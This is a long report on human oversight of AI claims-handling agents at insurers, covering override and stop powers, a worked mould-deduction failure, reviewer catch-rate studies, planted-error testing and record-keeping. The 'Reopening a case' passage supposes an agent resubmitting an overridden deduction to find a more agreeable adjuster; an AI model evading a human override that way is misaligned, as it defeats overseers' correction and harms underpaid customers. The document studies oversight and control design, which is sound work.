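Connecticut has gone beyond the national model before. It was the third state to adopt the NAIC's bulletin on AI, in February 2024, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) notes that the state added a yearly certification that the model lacks. A certificate signed in January can't cover a photo model that its vendor replaces in March, so continuous testing would fill a gap. Udoma's *CT regulates the use of AI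 in state health plans* (2026) reported in September that the state also has new rules for AI in its employees' health plans and a related partnership plan. Those plans have more than 270,000 members, but the rules are separate from the insurance department's proposal.

Under the EU's AI Act, the human overseer of a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to interrupt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

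That wording clearly covers three of the four powers. The power to disregard an output covers refusing approval, the power to reverse it covers changing it later, and the stop button covers a general halt. Holding one case probably comes under the broader power to "intervene" in the system's operation. Under Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how quickly oversight must work or whose consent an overseer needs. An insurer could require its adjusters to send a form to another department for each override and still argue that they were "able" to override, although few of them would do so.

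These duties won't cover home claims, but a home insurer could still borrow the idea of a safe state if it defines one carefully. For the burst-pipe agent, a safe state might mean that no new payments or letters go out, and that an adjuster can see every unfinished claim and the insurer's deadline for answering it. Switching the agent off would not be safe if it left half its claims in a queue nobody could open.

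### Rules for disagreements

The table makes it easier to override the agent in the customer's favour than against them, because underpaid customers often don't complain and an insurer can only correct a refusal it knows was wrong. One could argue for the opposite, since an insurer that discovers it wrongly refused $1,800 can pay it next month, but money it wrongly pays is usually gone because the homeowner has spent it on repairs.

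Easy overrides could also help a dishonest adjuster, who might cancel every deduction on jobs done by a friend's building firm. Requiring a second signature on each override would make that harder, but for $1,800 overrides it would save money only if more than about 4.4% of them were wrong, the same break-even point as for reviewing refusals. The insurer can sample overrides afterwards to find out whether the error rate is that high and check whether the same contractor keeps benefiting.

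**When two reviewers disagree.** Suppose one adjuster thinks the mould exclusion applies to an $1,800 claim and another doesn't. Splitting the difference would settle the claim quickly, but at $900, an amount neither adjuster thinks is right. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a user of remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd, generally can't act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The insurer could adapt this rule to refusals and pay the homeowner unless both adjusters agreed to refuse. That would be cheaper than paying a third person to decide. For a $180,000 fire claim with signs of arson, a third person is worth the cost, and it should be a senior adjuster who specialises in coverage and has a few days to decide.

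**When a manager has a cost target.** A manager whose bonus depends on lower claims costs shouldn't be able to overrule an adjuster who sided with the customer. The manager may be right about the policy, but nobody could tell whether the decision was based on the policy or the bonus. Managers still need a way to deal with an adjuster who overpays claims. They can ask a senior adjuster without a cost target to review the claim, lower the original adjuster's payment limit for future claims, or issue written guidance on mould that applies to every customer. In states where only clinicians may refuse to cover medical care, a manager without a clinical licence also can't reinstate a refusal that a clinician has overturned.

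If an adjuster can accept the agent's proposal with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, a tired adjuster will accept more proposals. An adjuster who overrides the agent to pay a customer more should only have to choose a reason from a short list, such as "not mould" or "exclusion doesn't apply", which also makes it easy to count how often the same problem occurs. A full written reason makes sense when someone reduces a payment, overrules a colleague or restarts the agent after a stop. Accepting the agent's proposal to refuse a claim should also take some effort. For example, the adjuster could have to mark the mould on the photograph and pick the clause that excludes it.

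**Reopening a case.** An agent that pursues a goal might try to get around an override by submitting the same deduction again, perhaps reaching a more agreeable adjuster. After an override, the policy check should block any proposal from the agent to lower the amount the person set. If new evidence arrives, such as a plumber's report that the leak had gone on for months, the agent can send it to the adjuster who made the decision, but it shouldn't be able to reopen the claim itself.

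### Overriding the $1,800 refusal

Suppose the first adjuster was busy and approved the $6,100 with the deduction. The homeowner reads the letter and phones. The call-centre employee doesn't have the authority to decide about mould, but she can put a hold on the claim. She does this so the agent doesn't close it, and passes the claim to a second adjuster.

The second adjuster enlarges the photographs and sees that the dark patches are old water stains. The burst pipe soaked that wall, so it needs replacing regardless of the stains, and the $1,800 is part of the repair cost. He selects "not mould" from the list and changes the amount owed from $6,100 to $7,900. He doesn't need approval because the change is within his $25,000 limit and favours the customer. The insurer has already paid $6,100, so he sends the remaining $1,800 to the same account.

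Besides correcting the payment, the insurer should send the homeowner a new letter withdrawing the original letter's statement that the house had mould. The agent may also have copied "mould" into the property's record, where the underwriting department could use it to raise the price at renewal. The second adjuster probably can't edit underwriting records, so his override should automatically send a correction to every system that received the original finding.

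If the first adjuster had noticed the stains before approving anything, she could have refused the proposal and entered $7,900 herself. The homeowner would have received all the money at once and never seen the wrong letter.

### Stopping the agent after 340 errors

That week, a supervisor sees that adjusters have chosen "not mould" on eleven claims, compared with one or two in a normal week. The vendor updated its photo model eight weeks ago. It later turns out that the new version mistakes old water stains for mould, and that 340 customers have lost an average of $1,200 each. Adjusters approved all of those deductions, so requiring approval did not prevent the error.

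The supervisor calls the duty manager, who at this point has only eleven overrides and a suspected fault to go on. The agent makes about nine mould deductions a day, and having adjusters assess those claims from scratch might cost an extra $50 each, or $450 a day. If the fault is real, about six customers a day lose $1,200 each, or $7,200 in total. Stopping the deductions is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above $450 ÷ $7,200, or about 6%. Stopping the whole agent would cost far more, because it would also delay claims that have nothing to do with mould. She should first stop only the mould deductions, then widen the stop if the evidence gets worse.

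To freeze new actions, the duty manager changes a setting in the policy check so that it blocks any payment with a mould deduction. Because the check runs at every tool call, the change also stops payments under tokens that haven't expired. She also cancels approvals that adjusters gave this morning but the agent hasn't used, and holds the letters waiting to go out. The same photo model produces the repair estimates, so she asks two adjusters to check twenty recent ones before the end of the day. If those are wrong too, the agent will have to stop handling water claims altogether.

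Some claims will be half finished, with the money paid but no letter sent, or the reverse. Someone has to go through them one by one.

**The insurer finds the affected cases** by searching for every claim for which the new version of the photo model returned a finding of mould, because checking only customers who complained would miss most of them. Suppose the search produces 520 claims with a deduction. Adjusters recheck all of them at $40 each, for $20,800, and find that 180 deductions were right and 340 were wrong. The search should also include claims that the finding harmed in other ways, for example by leading the agent to ask for so many photographs that the homeowner gave up.

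Restoring the old photo model may not be enough to make the agent safe again. AM Best's Edin Imsirovic told regulators that a modern AI system can include the prompt, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions as well as the model, according to the NAIC minutes. If the burst-pipe agent keeps notes between claims, it may have noted that dark patches after a burst pipe are usually mould, and it could keep making the deduction with the old model. The insurer therefore needs a saved copy of the whole system from before the update, and it has to remove notes the agent has made since then.

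The 520 rechecked claims are a useful test of the restored system, which should not reduce the 340 payments but should still detect mould in the other 180 claims. Whether the vendor still offers the old model depends on the contract. If the old model is unavailable, adjusters will have to judge the photographs until a version passes the test.

Restoring the system doesn't correct the claims it has already decided. At the same NAIC meeting, the Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov raised the July 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which the security company's faulty update disabled computers at airlines and other businesses. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but its customers' staff spent days repairing many of the computers by hand.

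The insurer owes 340 × $1,200, or $408,000, plus interest where state law requires it, and should pay without waiting for customers to ask. A simple program can work out each amount from the adjusters' findings, and a manager can approve the whole list, so the agent needn't be involved. Some homeowners will have left the wall unrepaired because they couldn't afford the repair, and the damage may have spread. An adjuster should look at those claims individually, since $1,200 may no longer cover the work.

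If the recheck also finds customers whom the photo model overpaid, the insurer may have a right to ask for the money back, but it would usually be wiser not to. Those customers relied on the insurer's own decision, and pursuing a few hundred dollars from each could cost more than it recovers.

The insurer should write to each affected customer, stating plainly that it made a mistake, how much it is paying, and whom to call if the delay caused further damage. State rules or an agreement with the state regulator may also require the insurer to report the error. Even if they don't, the insurer would be wise to report an error of this size before customers complain. The regulator can ask about it later anyway, and the insurer could defend its handling of the error much more easily with a list of 340 repaid claims than with a list of complaints.

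Then the two people who can restart the agent look at the test results. They might allow mould proposals again, with a second adjuster checking every deduction for the first month.

### Decisions that money can't repair

The insurer could correct the mould error fairly easily by paying the money it owed. Some of an agent's other mistakes do harm that an override can't undo.

Suppose an agent that handles premiums misreads a bank record and lets a home policy lapse on Friday for non-payment. On Sunday the kitchen catches fire. If someone finds the mistake, the insurer can restore the policy from Friday and pay for the kitchen. But the homeowner may have spent those days believing they had no cover, or may have bought a second policy at a higher price. With a car policy, the police might have stopped the driver for being uninsured, and the insurer couldn't easily remove a conviction even if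 it reimbursed the fine.

Decisions about treatment are harder to reverse. If an agent delays a scan for six weeks and the scan then shows cancer, the insurer can't give the patient back those six weeks, even if it approves everything the doctor asks for from then on. A hold doesn't help this patient either, because it prolongs the delay that causes the harm.

The power to change a decision afterwards is therefore much less useful for these actions, and the insurer has to rely on refusing approval before they take effect. It can also build in a delay. The agent could propose that a policy lapse in two weeks, so that a person has time to check the payment and the customer has time to object. But if the agent stops while a request for urgent treatment is waiting, the request should go to a clinician within hours, and the insurer should approve it if no clinician can review it in time. The insurer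 will then pay for some unnecessary scans, but only on days when its system fails.

Payments to a fraudster's account belong with these cases, even though they involve only money, because the bank may not be able to recover the money once the fraudster has transferred it elsewhere.

### Handling claims while the agent is off

At the August NAIC meeting, Vermont's Mary Block compared planning for an agent's shutdown to planning for a key employee's disappearance, and said she would treat it as part of disaster recovery. For an insurer that relies heavily on its agent, a shutdown would be more like losing most of a department's staff.

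Suppose 100 water claims arrive each working day. The insurer used to have 20 adjusters who each settled five a day, but it kept only eight after introducing the agent. With the agent off, they can settle 40 claims a day, so the queue grows by 60 customers a day. After ten working days, 600 are waiting. Even if the agent is then switched back on and handles all the new claims, the eight adjusters need 15 working days to clear the backlog. In practice they would need longer, because they would also be checking the agent's proposals.

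State deadlines for answering and paying claims still apply when an insurer turns off its AI agent. The insurer could arrange in advance for an outside adjusting firm to send adjusters at short notice, though other insurers will want them too after a big storm. It could handle claims from families who can't live in their homes first, and pay part of their hotel costs. It could process small claims with a clear invoice using a fixed rule that doesn't need the agent.

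These numbers also affect whether anyone will stop the agent. A duty manager who knows that stopping it will add 60 people to the queue each day will want to be very sure there is a fault, even though the company's rules let her act on a suspicion. Keeping twelve adjusters instead of eight would cut the queue's daily growth from 60 to 40, but the four extra salaries would reduce the savings that justified the agent.

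An insurer can test how it would cope by turning the agent off for a day every few months, preferably without warning the adjusters. The exercise would show whether the duty manager can stop new payments within a minute, and whether eight people can settle 40 claims when they have spent most of the year approving the agent's work. It would also give the insurer evidence to show an examiner. Imsirovic told the regulators that a company should have an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. A drill is weaker evidence than a real stop, but an insurer whose agent has never had a serious fault may have no other example.

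## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

In the invented mould case, adjusters approved all 340 wrong deductions. Real reviewers would probably have caught some. In two experiments from 2026, people who checked an AI agent's finished work caught 39% and 54% of its hidden errors. They had far more time for each case than some insurance reviewers have had.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-documented insurance case comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer, and involves little AI and no agent. Cigna has a list called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) of the tests and treatments it will pay for with each illness. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending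 an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each claim.

Former employees told the reporters that the doctors saw no patient records. If so, working more slowly would hardly have helped, because nothing on the screen could show that the software was wrong. A second doctor's review didn't always help either. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a Maryland man's deficiency, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the man's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

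Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and called it "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed in an interview broadcast by OPB that the software approves matching claims automatically, but said the 300,000 were all denials.

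The counts and times come from journalists' reading of Cigna's own records, and the company didn't answer detailed questions about them. The records are fairly strong evidence that the reviews were very short, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. The legality of the practice is still in dispute.

### UnitedHealth and the "90% error rate"

The output of UnitedHealth's nH Predict is more like an agent's recommendation. The tool compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how long she will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. The estates of two patients sued in November 2023, and their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth let the prediction replace doctors' judgment, told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not.

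UnitedHealth told Medical Economics that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide, and told Healthcare Dive that the suit has no merit. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that a judge has let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith continue, but that doesn't establish that the allegations are true. The 1% target has better support than the other allegations, because *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) attributes it to internal documents of naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool.

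The 90% error rate is the best-known number in the case and also the weakest. The complaint alleges "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they can't yet prove, that patients win more than 90% of their appeals, and it calls this an error rate. As Potter explains, the figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. People who appeal aren't a random sample of those who were refused. Families with a strong case and a helpful doctor are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some of the sickest patients can't manage an appeal, so there may also be many wrong denials that nobody challenged.

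A reversal rate shows little about how many denials were wrong when most denials are never appealed. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare programme, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all denials. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

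A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have left out a document and then sent it with the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds that an independent body automatically reviews any denial that a Medicare Advantage plan upholds, which may make the plans more careful at the first appeal. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. The reversal rate in the complaint is therefore not unusual enough to show that an algorithm was at fault. The complaint's other figure, that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, comes from a study of a different kind of plan, sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

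If these accounts are right, Cigna's reviewers lacked time and records, and UnitedHealth's lacked the authority to disagree. Neither case shows how well people review when they have all three.

### Experiments on people checking AI

In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better only where the person alone was more accurate than the AI alone. Most of those experiments used systems that gave a single prediction, whereas newer experiments use agents, which hand over a finished piece of work.

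In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden mistake. Although the participants knew that the test covered only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which there was a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

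An adjuster is in a similar position when the screen shows ticks beside "policy in force" and "payee confirmed". Both ticks may be correct, but neither helps the adjuster judge whether the dark patches are mould.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference may be the time it took to fix the code, so more time wouldn't necessarily have helped those who missed the mistake. Skill probably mattered too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For an insurer, this is a reason to choose reviewers who know mould and policy wording over those who know the software.

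Showing reviewers an agent's work more clearly may not help them much. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. The reviewers saw the usual log of the agent's steps for some answers, and for others an improved display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Their accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the improved display, which isn't a meaningful difference in such a small study.

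The detailed results are more discouraging, because they imply that the reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, a catch rate of 54%. The improved display helped only by stopping them from rejecting two correct answers. It also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. In an earlier study in the same series, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked "reasonable", as steps 1 to 7 of the burst-pipe claim also do.

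Both studies were small, and neither involved insurance. But they suggest that the 50% catch rate assumed in calculating when a review is worth its cost is realistic, or perhaps slightly high.

Medical studies show how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway people who would otherwise have answered correctly. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

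Real software might not make the mistakes that the researchers invented, so an insurer shouldn't expect the same numbers. But the direction of the effect is well supported. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy but wrong advice lowered it below the level people reached without advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help. An adjuster at a desk can't touch the wall or smell the mould, so the $1,800 deduction is hard to check, and people tend to accept outputs like that.

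Asking the AI for further analysis may not help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and further analysis by the model didn't restore it.

### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also give an AI's answer too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but on average its predictions didn't make them more accurate. The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's, but not far enough.

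They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. An adjuster could easily make this mistake with the burst-pipe claim. She looks at a bad photograph and thinks the patches are probably mould, then feels almost certain when she sees that the agent agrees, although it used the same photograph.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions with their own judgment better, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This conflicts with insurers' usual plan to show a person the agent's proposal and ask for approval. The AI in that experiment was an image classifier that gave only probabilities, so people might work better with an agent that gives reasons. However, a trial with a language model wasn't encouraging. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical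 Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial of 50 physicians, published in 2024, found a median diagnostic score of 76% for those who had the model and 74% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

The evidence on claims adjusters is mostly anecdotal. TechSpot retells the account of Jackson, a former adjuster who said that his employer's AI often misclassified claims and wrote faulty summaries that staff had to deal with. Those adjusters evidently caught some errors, but we can't tell from his account how many they missed.

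### What reviewers need

A useful test is whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best suggested it to state regulators in August, according to the NAIC minutes.

An insurer can calculate how much time its reviewers have for each proposal. If an agent produces 1,000 proposals a day and eight reviewers each work seven hours, they have about 3.4 minutes per proposal on average.

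8 × 7 × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 cases = 3.4 minutes per case

In 3.4 minutes, an adjuster can read the agent's summary of the burst-pipe claim and glance at the photographs, but she can't phone the plumber. The earlier calculations assumed a $40 review, or 40 minutes at $60 an hour, so an insurer that gives reviewers 3.4 minutes shouldn't expect the same catch rate. If it sent them only the 100 most important proposals, they would have 34 minutes for each.

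*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that a core weakness of human oversight is approval fatigue, in which people who have to confirm every step soon start confirming without reading. Microsoft argued that companies should ask people to review only the actions that matter most or are most uncertain. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose, which a fraud ring could do by filing hundreds of dull, genuine-looking claims before the one it cares about.

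*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can review their output. It warns that this can begin well before any failure gets past reviewers, and that reviewers may gradually lose the skills they need.

More time helps reviewers little if they see only what the agent selected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". The X-ray experiment supports this, because the radiologists did improve when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. For the burst-pipe claim, the equivalent would be the plumber's report, photographs from before the leak and a conversation with the homeowner.

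The order in which the adjuster sees the information probably matters too. She could look at the original photographs and record whether she sees mould before she sees the agent's $1,800 deduction. This would take little extra time if she had to answer only that one question.

Reviewers' authority depends partly on what happens to them when they disagree with the agent. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow. An insurer should leave speed out of reviewers' appraisals, or at least give accuracy more weight, and check that those who disagree with the agent most often don't get worse ratings for it. It still needs to identify reviewers who disagree for no good reason, which requires knowing which of the agent's proposals were wrong.

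### Measuring the catch rate

An insurer can test whether its reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by planting errors. It takes closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, introduces one error into each, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal queue. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used this method to test AI reviewers of scientific papers, with 145 planted errors. Some changed a number so that it contradicted a table elsewhere in the paper, and others reversed a conclusion but left its evidence in place. Both types would work for insurance claims. A letter could give the mould deduction as $1,600 when the file has $1,800, or the agent's summary could describe a slow leak when the plumber reported a burst. The payment system has to recognise the planted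 claims so that no money or letter goes out when a reviewer misses the error.

Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points either way. The true rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. That is precise enough to judge the department but not individuals. Each of the eight reviewers would see only 25 of the planted errors, and the margin for one person would be about 19 points. If 50 of the errors concerned mould, the margin for mould would be about 14 points.

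The insurer also has to count how often reviewers change correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 200 errors. It should plant only errthat two senior adjusters, working separately, agree are errors. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people who judged 60 outputs of an AI system agreed on only 83% of them. If the adjusters disagree that often about what the policy covers, a low catch rate might only mean that the reviewers interpreted the policy differently.

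Planted errors should be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the coding experiment, two-thirds of the tasks contained a mistake. People who review an agent that is wrong 2% of the time have much less reason to be suspicious.

Alertness may also fade quickly. In the coding experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are too small to rely on, though the pattern fits common experience. The overall catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first results. Practice could explain some of that improvement, but promptly telling reviewers which planted errors they missed takes little effort and may make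 them better at the job.

Planted errors test how well reviewers catch mistakes. To estimate how many of the agent's real errors get past them, the insurer needs experienced adjusters to redo a random sample of the decisions the reviewers approved, working from the original files without seeing the first answer. By the same calculation as for raising the agent's payment limit, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision if 1% are wrong. If the adjusters notice only 60% of the errors, they need 498 decisions to have the same chance of finding one. Appealed claims can't replace the random sample because customers choose which decisions to appeal, which is also why the reversal rate in the UnitedHealth case isn't an error rate.

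Many insurers will find it easier to report an override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change. But this rate proves very little without the other numbers. Four hypothetical departments that each review 1,000 proposals illustrate this.

| Department | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones changed | Override rate | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
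| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| Poor agent, careful reviewers | 160 | 150 | 0 | 15% | 10 |
| Good agent, distrustful reviewers | 20 | 10 | 140 | 15% | 150 |

An insurer that tells an examiner "our people override 2% of proposals" could be describing either department. A sudden change in the rate is more informative, as when the supervisor in the mould case saw eleven "not mould" overrides in one week. Even then, someone has to check the claims to find out whether the agent or the reviewers changed.

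### Should a second AI check the first?

If people miss about half of an agent's errors and have 3.4 minutes for each case, it may be worth considering another AI system as the checker. It could read all 1,000 files in full, and its accuracy wouldn't drop from fatigue during the day.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested an AI critic on 500 applications for business insurance. One agent recommended whether to accept each application. The critic, a second agent told to act as a sceptical reviewer, listed the problems it found, and the first agent then revised its recommendation. Wrong recommendations fell from 40 to 20, which raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. The first agent wrongly recommended accepting 18 risky applications without the critic and 5 with it. The share of outputs with unsupported statements fell from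 11.3% to 3.8%. The median processing time rose from 15 to 20 minutes, compared with 120 minutes for a person working alone.

The improvement is worth five minutes of computer time. It doesn't show that the critic is as good as a human reviewer, because the experts' decisions were treated as the correct answers and so scored 100% by definition. Both agents also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are likely to miss some of the same mistakes. Newer models have since surpassed it.

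How much that matters depends on which errors are left. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, a critic removes 50, and human reviewers would catch 60 of the 100 without the critic. If the errors the critic misses are no harder for people to spot than the rest, the reviewers catch 30 of the remaining 50, and 20 get through. But if the critic finds only errors that the reviewers would have caught anyway, the reviewers catch just 10 more, and 40 get through, as many as without the critic. The insurer would also have told its reviewers that a second system had checked every file, which could make them less careful.

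Other recent evidence is mixed. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, an AI judge agreed with one human evaluator on 80% of the outputs and with the other on 73%, not far below the 83% on which the evaluators agreed with each other. But the judge came from the same family of models as the system it assessed, so the two could have shared mistakes that this comparison would partly hide.

*EnvOS* (2026) tested a simpler step than adding a second model: displaying the current policy again just before an agent approved a claim. Agents had to approve simulated insurance claims after the relevant policy had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed all ten cases without the extra display and got five right with it, a difference that could still be chance in so small a test (p = 0.0625). Claude Sonnet 5 improved with the same step. Showing an agent the source document again just before it decides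 is cheap enough to try before paying for a second agent.

A second model is probably most useful for deciding which cases people should review. It should come from a different developer and work from the original photographs and policy, without the first agent's explanation. The insurer can test it with the same planted errors that it uses on its staff. If the two systems disagree on 80 of the day's 1,000 claims, the eight reviewers can spend 42 minutes on each. The insurer still needs the random sample, because if both models mistake old water stains for mould, they will agree on those claims and comparing them won't flag the error.

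## What must be recorded so that one decision can be reconstructed?

The insurer in the mould case could find its 520 affected claims because its records linked each deduction to a version of the photo model. To reconstruct the decision on one homeowner's claim, it also needs to know why the agent took $1,800 off the payment, what the adjuster looked at before approving the deduction, and which wording of the mould exclusion applied that day. It needs a decision record, which holds everything it keeps about one decision, from the photographs to the letter. It assembles this record from an audit trail, a log in time order that reveals later tampering.

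### What claim files already have to contain

US regulators expected insurers to keep similar records long before AI agents existed. NAIC's *Unfair Property/Casualty Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997), a text for states to adopt, requires enough detail in each claim file to "permit reconstruction of the insurer's activities". The insurer must mark each relevant document with the date it received, processed or mailed it. If it refuses a claim because of an exclusion, it must cite the exclusion in writing and document the refusal in the file. For car claims, it must also itemise in dollars any deduction for wear or depreciation.

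Under NAIC's *Market Conduct Record Retention and Production Model Regulation* (2004), the file for a home claim includes adjusters' logs, estimates, notes, recorded phone calls and any claims manual needed to review the case. The file must be clear enough that "pertinent events and dates of these events can be reconstructed".

State rules use similar wording and sometimes add to it. *File and Record Documentation* in the California Code of Regulations also covers the insurer's own actions. *File and record documentation* in the Alaska Administrative Code requires enough detail to identify "all persons participating in those events". The Missouri Code of State Regulations requires an insurer that keeps rating or underwriting records on a computer to also let examiners see the records from which it entered the data.

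These rules apply whether a person or an AI agent handles the claim. But they were written when examiners could expect an adjuster to fill gaps in the file. If an adjuster wrote "mould, excluded", an examiner could phone her two years later and ask what she had seen. If an agent made the decision, its model may no longer exist by then, so the file has to contain what an adjuster would have remembered.

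The 2004 model lets an insurer that sends letters from a template and an electronic mailing list keep the template and proof of mailing instead of every letter. The burst-pipe agent writes each letter from scratch, so the insurer has to keep them all.

### Records of a model and records of a decision

European guidance focuses more on how companies build AI systems. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records of training data, test data and modelling methods, so that others can trace and reproduce the work. For higher-risk systems, it includes, only as an illustration, a table that its stakeholder group drew up in 2021. The table lists eleven kinds of record, including the reasons for using AI, the staff involved, the choice of algorithm, the code and how the company measures performance.

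The photo model's records might show that the vendor trained the model on two million photographs and that it recognised mould correctly in 94% of tests, but not which photographs it received from this homeowner or what it found in them. The decision record would show both, so the insurer needs it to answer the homeowner. It wouldn't show that the training photographs included hardly any old water stains, so the insurer also needs the model's records to find out why 340 deductions were wrong.

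appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, separates the two in a similar way. Experiment tracking lets a company trace a model back to its training data, while an inference log records what happens each time the model runs. EIOPA implicitly requires some of the latter too, because it expects an insurer to explain, if a customer asks, how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them.

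The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, which don't include those that handle home claims. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

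The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for companies that provide these systems, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep these logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires, so an insurer may have to keep them longer.

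| Rule or guidance | What it mainly covers | How long the insurer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC's 1997 model | The handling of each claim | Basic claim data for the current year and the two before |
| NAIC's 2004 model | The claim file, including manuals and letters | The year the claim closes plus three; some states may choose five |
| New Hampshire's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack | The claim file | The year the claim closes plus five |
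| EIOPA's example table | How a company built and tested a model | No period given |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events while a high-risk system runs | At least six months |

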